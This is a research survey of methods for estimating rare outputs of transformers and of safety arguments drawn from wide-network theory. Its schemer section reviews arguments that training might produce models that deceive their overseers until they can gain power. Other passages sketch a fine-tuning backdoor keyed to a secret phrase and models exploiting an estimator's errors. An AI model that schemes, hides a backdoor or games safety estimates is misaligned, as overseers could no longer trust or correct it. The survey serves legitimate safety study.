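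## Estimating rare outputs of trained transformers

Researchers can most easily test how much the failure of Gaussian assumptions matters for rare outputs on small transformers, because they can run these models billions of times and count how often an output occurs. Wu and Hilton (2024) built a benchmark this way in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* and compared several methods that estimate the same probabilities from far fewer runs.

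### Counting rare tokens

The benchmark uses three trained transformers of width 512, with one, two and four layers. Each model takes a short random text and assigns a score, the logit, to every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the output. The task is to estimate the probability that a random text makes the model output a chosen target token.

The texts come from eight distributions that draw each token independently, so the exact probability of any text is easy to compute. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, for example, and another English words in random order. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion texts (2³²) from each distribution through each model and picked up to 256 targets per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to roughly 65,536 runs, in which plain sampling would rarely produce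 a given target.

### Extrapolation and search

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary samples, fits a distribution to its late activations or logits, and estimates the probability of the rare output from the tail of that distribution. The simplest version records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit and treats this gap as Gaussian. If the gap averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a gap of zero, where the target has the highest logit, is five standard deviations below the mean, and the Gaussian gives the target a probability of about 3 in 10 million.

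Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) assumes less. It takes the activation vector from which the model computes its logits, rescales it so that its coordinates are uncorrelated, and splits it into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. Combining the first part from one text with the remainder from another turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The artificial samples have the right distribution only if the two parts are independent. Lack of correlation guarantees this when the vector is Gaussian, but not in general.

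Importance sampling searches for texts that produce the target by drawing from a different distribution, under which the target is more likely. It then weights each text to correct for the change, so a text that is 1,000 times more likely under the new distribution gets a weight of 1/1,000. One version raises the probability of each token separately, according to how much that token increases the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through the space of texts, changing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that produce the target only in combination.

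Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A tenfold overestimate gives a loss of 1.4 and a tenfold underestimate gives 6.7. An estimate of zero would give an infinite loss, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities. The table gives average losses. Its last column converts a second measure, the squared error of the logarithm, into a typical factor by which the estimates were off.

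| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | factor of 14 |
| Gaussian gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | factor of 12 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | factor of 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | factor of 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | factor of 5 |

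Importance sampling did best, and the Gaussian method barely improved on giving every target the same probability. The Gaussian method's fitted curve had four adjustable parameters for each input distribution, so it could have corrected an error common to all targets, such as tails that are all heavier than Gaussian by a similar amount. Its poor result therefore means that the number of standard deviations between a target's logit and the largest logit hardly predicts which targets are rarer. This isn't a clean test of whether the activations are Gaussian, because the difference between one logit and the largest of 48,262 would not be Gaussian even if all the logits were.

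The QLD result is more direct evidence about the activations. QLD became more accurate with many more samples, but levelled off at a lower accuracy than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute the remaining error to the assumption of independence. Evidently, a trained model's activations still have other dependences that matter in the tail after their correlations are removed.

Search isn't always the better method. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a particular hash, but treating the output as random would immediately give its probability. Wu and Hilton also prefer extrapolation because training against its estimate could lower the probability of a failure that no search has found. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is ordinary adversarial training, since it means finding bad inputs and training on them.

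### Scoring without the answers

In practice, the true probabilities are unknown, so estimates cannot be fitted to them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore repeated the comparison without the fit, using a loss that stays finite at zero and can weigh overestimates and underestimates equally. They also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which made QLD more accurate. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in the same routine but expected them to have no effect.

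| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| QLD, corrected | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 |

The two older approaches now rank in the opposite order. Importance sampling often found no text that produced the target and returned zero. For a one-in-ten-million event, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 330, while a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of about 3. The reversal therefore mostly reflects how often a method returned zero, not how accurate its other estimates were. The penalty for a zero also depends on a constant that Parulekar and Liu had to choose, and raising it steeply lowers the losses of importance sampling. Still, a heavy penalty is reasonable, because someone checking a model for a dangerous output would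 find an estimate of zero reassuring.

Multilevel splitting, their own method, estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors from ordinary texts and keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target. It copies these until there are 2,000 again, then moves the copies around at random without letting any fall below the cutoff for that 40%. It repeats this until the vectors produce the target, then multiplies the surviving fractions to get the estimate. A one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is roughly 10⁻⁹.

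The random moves have to keep the vectors realistic, so the method needs a model of how activations are distributed. It therefore tests the Gaussian assumption more directly. Parulekar and Liu tried several distributions on 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs and the two-layer model, and counted estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. A Gaussian gave 11 such estimates. Heavier-tailed Student's t distributions gave six with ten degrees of freedom, one with five and none with three. The choice of activation model made little difference for two other input distributions. A Gaussian can thus be adequate for some inputs and useless for others, and the number of samples that is practical to compute may be too small to show which case applies.

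The default version treats the rescaled coordinates as independent. Letting them share one random scale, as in the scale mixtures that describe random attention heads, fixed the only target that had failed at five degrees of freedom. One target is too little evidence that trained activations follow such a mixture, but it is consistent with the QLD result.

Splitting takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets, and it outperformed splitting when Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates more heavily. The rarest true probabilities are also uncertain, because a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the least certain probabilities, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently, though it kept an advantage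 on the rarer remaining targets.

### Rare responses to a fixed prompt

All these targets are single tokens, which a developer could filter out. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate how often a model writes a harmful response of many tokens. They fix the prompt instead of sampling it, and the randomness comes from the model's sampling of its words, so the result doesn't measure how rare the dangerous prompts are. The paper extends the problem Wu and Hilton posed but doesn't correct their results.

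The method writes many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups. It then gives each group about the same number of continuations while preserving the group's total probability. Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished stories, with a combined probability of 0.02, look as if they might turn toxic. The method replaces them with 50 copies, each with a probability of 0.0004, and lets every copy continue differently. If five of the 50 end up toxic, the estimate is 0.002. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average whatever the grouping, but a poor grouping makes it noisy. They group by the model's internal activations early in a response and by a toxicity classifier's score later.

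With TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, the estimated probability of a toxic story for one prompt averaged 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. Direct sampling gave 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The close agreement is partly luck, because the direct figure comes from about 13 toxic stories among a million and has a standard error of 28%. A single run had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the estimate but still makes the method about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by the classifier's score alone made the method less efficient than direct sampling.

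They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on requests for harmful content, with 1,024 samples per run. Averaged over five runs, the estimates were off by 14% for disinformation, 16% for hate and harassment, and 26% for illegal goods, while the better of two competing methods was off by 31%, 44% and 100%. But these responses were not very rare: their probabilities were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. For disinformation, the estimates varied between runs about as much as they would with direct sampling of the same size. The variation was clearly smaller only for illegal goods, the rarest of the three.

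The samples remain useful if the definition of harm changes. After a run on TinyStories, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which made the event six to seven times more likely. Most versions of their method stayed within about 2% of the direct estimate, while the competing methods, which had steered towards the original event, were off by about 60%.

### ARC's plan for trained networks

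Sampling, however clever, works only if the event or its early signs turn up in the samples. ARC seeks mechanistic estimates to avoid this weakness, and cumulant propagation provides them for random MLPs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes how they might be extended to trained networks:

1. Monitor training and record structure as it enters the weights.
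2. Convert the record into advice, an extra input that tells the estimator about this structure.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

The second step treats weights as structure plus randomness. Suppose training adds one strong direction to a random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. The resulting matrix is very unusual among random matrices, but 2,000 numbers are enough to describe the added direction, compared with the matrix's million entries. Given those numbers as advice, the matrix is a typical draw from a known distribution, and a method designed for random weights might work again. The experiments on LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices showed that trained attention weights don't separate so neatly into structure and randomness, so useful advice would have to contain much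 more than a few strong directions.

ARC expects good advice to be a form of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A random string has high complexity but no structure, so complexity alone doesn't distinguish structure from randomness. A related measure, sophistication, counts only the part of the description that captures structure and leaves out the rest, which looks random.

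The game-playing system AlphaZero shows why running time matters too. It learned without human games, so the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights. This description is very short, but computing the weights from it means repeating the whole training run. ARC's researcher suggests that advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

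This is the least developed part of the plan. The researcher writes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign. The fourth step adds another difficulty, because a model trained to lower an estimate may learn to exploit the estimator's errors instead of becoming safer.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The plan can work only if useful advice exists. According to ARC's no-coincidence principle, it does, because there is a structural reason whenever a network behaves in a way that would be extremely unlikely under a simple probabilistic estimate. The computational no-coincidence conjecture, which Eric Neyman set out for ARC in 2025, turns the principle into a precise claim about random circuits.

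The circuits are reversible and map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If their outputs behave like independent random strings, each output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so about 2ⁿ of them should. The probability that none does is roughly exp(−2ⁿ), which is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. The conjecture is that there is a fast checking algorithm that accepts some short explanation for every circuit where none of these outputs ends in n zeros, and that rejects every possible explanation for 99% of random circuits.

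Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose replacing the circuits with wide random MLPs, which are closer to the systems of interest. This requires networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, but the outputs of ordinary ReLU networks become more alike with depth. They use the kernel recursion to show that correlations between inputs vanish with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has zero mean under a standard Gaussian.

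Tanh satisfies this condition, and so does ReLU after subtracting its mean, 1/√(2π). If two inputs have a correlation of 0.5, their correlation falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 after one, two and three layers of this shifted ReLU. With ordinary ReLU it rises to 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74. At finite width, a dependence of order 1/n remains, whereas in random circuits the dependence is exponentially small. Removing the 1/n dependence may require exponentially wide networks.

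Their version of the conjecture concerns tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and a depth proportional to log n. The property they consider is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs with entries ±1 gives an output whose n coordinates are all negative. This property is meant to be rare, but it holds in about 37% of networks if the outputs behave independently, because each output is all negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ and the expected number among the 2ⁿ inputs is therefore one. No algorithm can accept an explanation for every network with the property and still reject 99% of all networks. Using only the first n/2 coordinates would fix this, because the property would then hold with probability about exp(−2^(n/2)).

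Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. If it is, rare behaviour leaves traces that a short explanation can point to; otherwise, networks may often behave in unlikely ways for no reason that anyone could check. Even after a proof, ARC would still have work to do, because the conjecture guarantees only that explanations exist, and watching a training run may not reveal them.

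### Objections and replies

Cumulant propagation drops high-order terms because they are small in random networks, but gradient descent may enlarge them if that reduces the loss. Suppose three signs are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third is the product of the other two. Any two of them are independent, so a method that tracks only means and covariances can't distinguish them from three independent signs. It would estimate the probability that all three are +1 as 1/8, but the true value is 1/4. Higher-order methods miss relationships among more signs in the same way.

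ARC accepts that simple estimates can fail. It says that when one does, a better argument can explain the failure and be given to the estimator as advice. In the example, the advice would be the rule for the third sign. But this reply restates the no-coincidence principle, so it is only as strong as the evidence for that principle.

A network may also contain structure that is impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the code reveals more than running it does. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this way, studying the finished weights would fail to find it in the worst case. ARC proposes to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. This would require access to the whole training run, so it would help little with a downloaded model of unknown origin.

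Real inputs raise a different problem, because no formula describes what people will type into a chatbot. ARC accepts that it has to learn about inputs from samples. Its researcher argues that this is safe because, although training may have shaped the model to look good to its overseers, nothing has shaped the world's data to fool them. ARC would fit a distribution to the samples, then use the model's weights to estimate its behaviour on that distribution.

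This can save a lot of data. Suppose inputs are Gaussian with variance one and an unknown mean that is in fact zero, and the model fails whenever an input exceeds 3. Estimating the mean and using it to calculate the failure probability takes about 70 times fewer samples than counting failures. But this saving depends on assuming a Gaussian tail. If the inputs instead follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance, failures are about four times as frequent as the Gaussian formula predicts, even with a perfect estimate of the mean. For rare outputs, a seemingly harmless assumption about the inputs can therefore cause as much error as one about the activations. ARC's researcher says ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

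David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, has also criticised its plans in a sequence of posts about the obstacles they face, which ARC has drawn attention to on its blog. One post from May 2025, listed on GreaterWrong, covers mechanistic anomaly detection, which means recognising when a model gets a good result on some input for the wrong reasons. ARC responded in 2026 that much of its current agenda is newer than the sequence. It did not rebut the criticism of anomaly detection, saying that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture and that ARC has mostly set it aside while it studies why models perform well in the first place.

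## Safety arguments that borrow from wide-network theory

ARC explicitly uses ideas from wide-network theory to calculate how often a model fails. Other safety arguments depend on the theory less explicitly, through the assumption that training resembles drawing random networks until one fits the data, that training is nearly linear, or that a small model behaves like a large one. Each assumption is true of some infinitely wide network, but that network usually differs from a trained transformer in ways that matter to the argument.

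### Training as random sampling

If we draw random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly, the function it computes is a sample from the Bayesian posterior. The posterior probability of a function f that fits the training data is P(f), the probability that a random network computes f, divided by the total probability of all functions that fit. If SGD found functions with about the same probabilities, the distribution of random networks would largely determine what a trained network does, and the details of training would matter little.

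*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) tested this idea on Boolean functions and found similar probabilities. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, extended the test to image and text classifiers. Drawing random networks until one fit the data would have taken far too long. As *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) notes, a random function matches n binary labels with probability 1/2ⁿ, or about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ for 10,000 labels. Random networks do better than this on real data because they favour simple functions, but not by enough to make the method practical. Mingard and colleagues therefore sampled from the NNGP conditioned on the data, and this is the step that needs a limit theorem.

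In their main experiment, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They repeated the training a million times from different initial weights and stopped each run once the network made no errors on the training images. They identified each resulting function by its answers on 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. The trained networks and a million NNGP samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the samples. The probabilities of individual functions typically agreed within a factor of ten. They also correlated clearly for a convolutional network on pictures of clothing and for an LSTM, a recurrent network, on film reviews, but none of the networks tested had attention layers.

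No limit theorem explains this striking agreement. At infinite width, the NNGP posterior describes networks with only the last layer trained, on squared error. The NTK describes networks with all layers trained, as these were, yet it matched them less well. The functions found in ten million NTK samples accounted for only 65.8% of the trained networks. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the infinitesimal learning rate in NTK theory is responsible.

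The best defence of the idea is that changing the distribution of random networks changes how well trained networks generalise. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) changed the size of the initial weights in tanh networks to weaken their preference for simple functions, and the trained networks did significantly worse on simple targets.

Direct comparisons of SGD with random sampling give mixed results. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simple stand-in for a neural network, random sampling generalises worse as width increases and can do worse than gradient descent. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) finds that in binary neural networks, the advantage of gradient learning generally shrinks as the training set grows. This may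 explain why earlier experiments with datasets of different sizes disagreed.

The strongest version of the claim is that training samples from the posterior. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes this as likely false for real networks. A variant of SGD with added noise would sample from the posterior in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time.

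### Counting possible goals

A schemer is a model that performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, used the results of Mingard and colleagues in an argument that training tends to produce schemers:

1. Training selects among well-performing models roughly as random sampling would.
2. Random sampling favours simple algorithms.
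3. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, whereas an aligned model needs the possibly complicated goal that its developers intended.
4. Training therefore favours schemers.

Only the first premise needs a limit theorem, at least if the evidence for it comes from the NNGP. Hubinger leaned slightly towards accepting the premise and gave a separate argument for the case where the path of training matters.

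In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers the same results only weak evidence and guesses that the path does matter. He examines a version of the argument that counts goals instead of measuring their simplicity. If training rewards a model for collecting gold coins, a non-schemer has to value gold coins or something closely connected with them or with the reward. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it cares about the distant future, so there are "more" schemers. Carlsmith doubts that this alone makes a schemer likely, because training may be more apt to produce some kinds of model than others. He gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument, that scheming deserves serious consideration because so many goals could lead to it.

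Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. There are about 10^430,000,000 ways to assign sums to all pairs of four-digit numbers. Almost all the assignments that agree with a training set of 992 problems are wrong on the rest, yet networks trained on such a set learn to add. Networks that fit the training data but fail on new examples do exist, but ordinary training doesn't produce them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment that deliberately created some with test accuracy below 53%, whose weights were close to those of a normally trained network with 98.5% accuracy. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

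Defenders of the counting argument answer that it should count settings of the weights, not functions. A comment on the Alignment Forum version of the essay compares a network to a program in one megabyte of memory, or eight million bits. If a lookup table of the training data fills half the memory, the other four million bits can take any value. A 1,000-byte program that solves the task leaves almost all eight million bits free, so far more settings of the memory contain it. Counting this way predicts generalisation, so the overfitting example no longer refutes the counting argument.

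But this reply makes the original argument harder to complete, because it now requires counting the weight settings that produce schemers. Nobody in the dispute has done this, and Hubinger acknowledged in his reply to the essay that he had no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show that the result of a count depends on what one counts. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint. One commenter proposed counting all possible weight settings of an enormous transformer, and expected only a vanishingly small fraction of the superintelligent ones to be friendly. The author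 replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily.

Wide-network theory can settle what to count for random networks, because the distribution of initial weights specifies exactly how to draw them. Even small differences in simplicity could then matter a great deal. Carlsmith estimates that if a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, choosing the simplest one saves about 50 bits, or 50 parameters out of a trillion, which he considers a very small advantage. But if every additional bit halves a network's probability, 50 bits would favour the schemer by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Conversely, if each gradient step can halve the set of remaining goals, as Carlsmith supposes in another example, 50 steps would cancel that factor. The size of the schemer's advantage therefore depends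 almost entirely on whether training follows the distribution of random networks.

### What attention and feature learning change

Random transformers are also somewhat biased towards simplicity. *Neural Redshift* (2024) used them to generate sequences and found that these tended to be compressible. Layer normalisation and skip connections strengthened this bias, while attention pushed towards greater complexity. According to *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), transformers favour simple functions more than LSTMs do. The second premise therefore has some support beyond MLPs, at least for random weights.

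The first premise has less support. A standard attention layer with a fixed number of heads has no Gaussian limit, so the NNGP doesn't give the layer's distribution over functions. Even where a Gaussian limit exists, it describes fixed features, whereas a transformer learns where to attend. In the feature-learning limit for MLPs, networks with different random seeds all learn the same function, so there is no spread of trained functions to compare with a posterior.

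Feature learning also affects Belrose and Pope's argument against scheming. They argue that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change little when the input changes little, while a schemer must react sharply to subtle signs that nobody is watching. In a wide random network, the outputs for two inputs are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. If their correlation is cos θ, they have opposite signs with probability θ/π, which is 4.5% for a correlation of 0.99. But training can make a network represent two similar inputs very differently. If the representations end up at right angles, a random readout gives opposite signs half the time.

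Some evidence suggests that such functions are hard for transformers to learn. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites work by Hahn and Rofin, who found that functions sensitive to small input changes are hard to learn because they correspond to sharp minima of the loss. This evidence concerns transformers directly and doesn't rely on the NNGP. But it doesn't give the probability that a transformer will learn such a function, or show what happens when training rewards sensitivity to a few words, as it often does in language.

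Mingard and colleagues' experiments also could not have detected a rare failure. A network that fails on one input in a million would still classify all 100 test images correctly with probability 99.99%, so the researchers would usually have counted it as the same function as a network that never fails.

The function-prior argument is supported only at initialisation. Theorems give a well-defined distribution over functions for some wide random networks, and experiments suggest that SGD roughly follows this distribution on small classification tasks. Neither the theorems nor the experiments establish the first premise for trained transformers, so they don't support a high probability of scheming or one as low as 0.1%.

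### Fine-tuning as a small, predictable change

If the model's output stays linear in the weights during fine-tuning, the change in the output at an input x is a weighted sum of the tangent kernel's values between x and each fine-tuning example. A developer could then predict which behaviours a new dataset would affect. Inputs whose gradients are nearly orthogonal to those of the fine-tuning examples would keep their old outputs, which might include refusals of dangerous requests.

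Only the premise that the kernel stays fixed needs a limit theorem. Malladi and colleagues' results support this premise for some short fine-tuning runs with suitable prompts, but not in general. Their thresholds were also too loose to provide much evidence about behaviour that occurs on one input in a million.

A predictable change can still be harmful. Suppose a pretrained model has one feature that responds to ordinary requests and another that responds only to a secret phrase. Fine-tuning can change only the second feature's coefficient. The model remains exactly linear in its features, and its answers to ordinary requests don't change, but it now has a backdoor. Someone inspecting the kernel would find the backdoor only by evaluating the kernel on the secret phrase.

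### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Influence functions use a linear approximation to estimate how a training example affected a model's output. Suppose the weights minimise the average loss, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of that loss, called the Hessian. Giving example z a small extra weight ε moves the minimum by

Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. The output f(x) therefore changes by

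Δf(x) ≈ −ε ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Removing one of P examples corresponds to ε = −1/P. If H is replaced with the identity matrix, the formula becomes the tangent kernel between x and z times the error signal on z. Influence functions are closely related to the NTK, but they use gradients at the trained weights instead of the initial ones.

The influence estimate can be poor even for an exactly linear model. In ordinary linear regression, removing an example changes the fit by the influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where the leverage h measures how strongly the example determines its own prediction. The estimate is 1% too small when h = 0.01 and half the true change when h = 0.5. A wide network that fits every example exactly has no error on any of them, so the formula gives zero influence even to examples whose removal would change the model.

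Redundant data cause another problem. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may have no effect, but removing all 50 may leave the model unable to reproduce the fact. Adding up the 50 small influence scores would underestimate the effect of removing them all.

For language models, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) points out that influence functions approximate the effect of nudging the finished model while penalising other changes to it, rather than the result of retraining without an example. Retraining can take a different path and learn different features, which a calculation at the final weights can't capture. The paper checked its method by retraining a 67-million-parameter model 270 times with different groups of sentences removed, but warns that this check doesn't show that the scores predict the size of the effect of removal.

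More recently, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether high-scoring examples are even relevant. In *Under the Influence*, they retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled selections of text, with training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and compared three common ways of approximating the Hessian on grammatical patterns and factual knowledge. On average, the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact in question, and the kind of relevance varied between settings. Searching the top-ranked documents for the source of a harmful behaviour might therefore turn up useful leads but not the cause.

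The choice of layers also matters, although the formula sums over all the weights. This choice, and the way layers are combined, rest on experiments rather than a width limit. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) reports that the middle attention layers often give more reliable estimates than the first embedding layers, and that some alternatives to averaging across layers improve the results considerably.

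The best defence of influence functions is that a rough ranking can be enough. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used them to find biased comparisons in human feedback data. With only 50 validation examples, they accurately detected biases towards long answers and sycophancy (flattering the user). Detection of length bias did not improve with more examples, and detection of sycophancy stopped improving at about 100. Language models given up to 50 examples in their prompts struggled with the same task. But the researchers knew which biases to look for, and influence functions can't be used to find a failure that nobody has seen, because they need an example of the behaviour to trace.

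Experiments support using influence functions to rank training data for inspection. Wide-network theory does not support the stronger claim that they can predict what a language model would have done without certain pretraining data. That would require the model's features to stay fixed during pretraining, and existing evidence suggests that they change.

### From small models to large ones

If a network's behaviour converges as its width grows, two wide enough networks should behave alike. A developer could then test the smaller one and apply the results to the larger. This requires that a common limit exists, that the small model is already close to it, and that the behaviour of interest depends smoothly on whatever converges. Limit theorems can establish only the first condition, usually for a fixed amount of training.

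*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* makes a modest version of this argument when it suggests that its method may remain valid for models much larger than the 67-million-parameter one it tested. It cites a 2025 study by Khaddaj and colleagues, who found that training data tend to affect small and large models in correlated ways. But it also cites contrary evidence from a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues, who found that the most influential training texts share fewer words with the query in larger models. The same data can thus improve both small and large models, but through different examples.

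The experiments of Vyas and colleagues support the argument well for loss and typical predictions at a fixed training length. But developers usually increase depth and training data along with width, and longer training raises the width required for the argument to hold. A developer can partly check the assumption by training models of several widths and seeing whether the quantity of interest stops changing as width grows.

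### Rare and newly appearing behaviours

A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in what a model can do. If a model gets each step of a 100-step task right with probability 0.9, independently of the other steps, it completes the whole task about 3 times in 100,000. At 0.99 per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. The average loss per step falls by only about 0.1, but the success rate rises by a factor of 14,000. Someone who tested only the first model might conclude that models could not do the task.

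The probability of a rare output is also sensitive to small shifts in the logits. In the earlier example, a token's logit trails the highest one by a Gaussian gap with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. If the mean gap in a larger model is 9, that model outputs the token 12 times as often. A test of average behaviour could easily miss this change, and real tails may be further from Gaussian.

Small models may also lack a capability that a behaviour requires. Carlsmith lists situational awareness, a model's understanding of what it is and how its training works, among the requirements for scheming. A small model without it can't scheme, whatever its goals, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a larger model that has it will behave.

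In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) compared transformers' performance on copies of a text dataset that preserved interactions between tokens only up to a chosen order. They found that transformers stop improving on low-order interactions while still learning higher-order ones. A response triggered by a particular combination of words could therefore appear late in training, after the model has stopped improving on simpler patterns. The experiment tracked changes during training rather than across model sizes, so it is only indirect evidence about larger models.

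The claim that a small model's rate of rare failures carries over to a large one is unsupported, and so is the claim that a behaviour absent from the small model will stay absent. The first claim would be fairly easy to test on transformers of moderate width. Measuring a one-in-a-million rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 million runs, far fewer than Wu and Hilton used on their small transformers. Running the same texts through models of several widths, trained under μP on the same data, would show whether such rates converge as width grows, and how much more width that takes than convergence of the loss.
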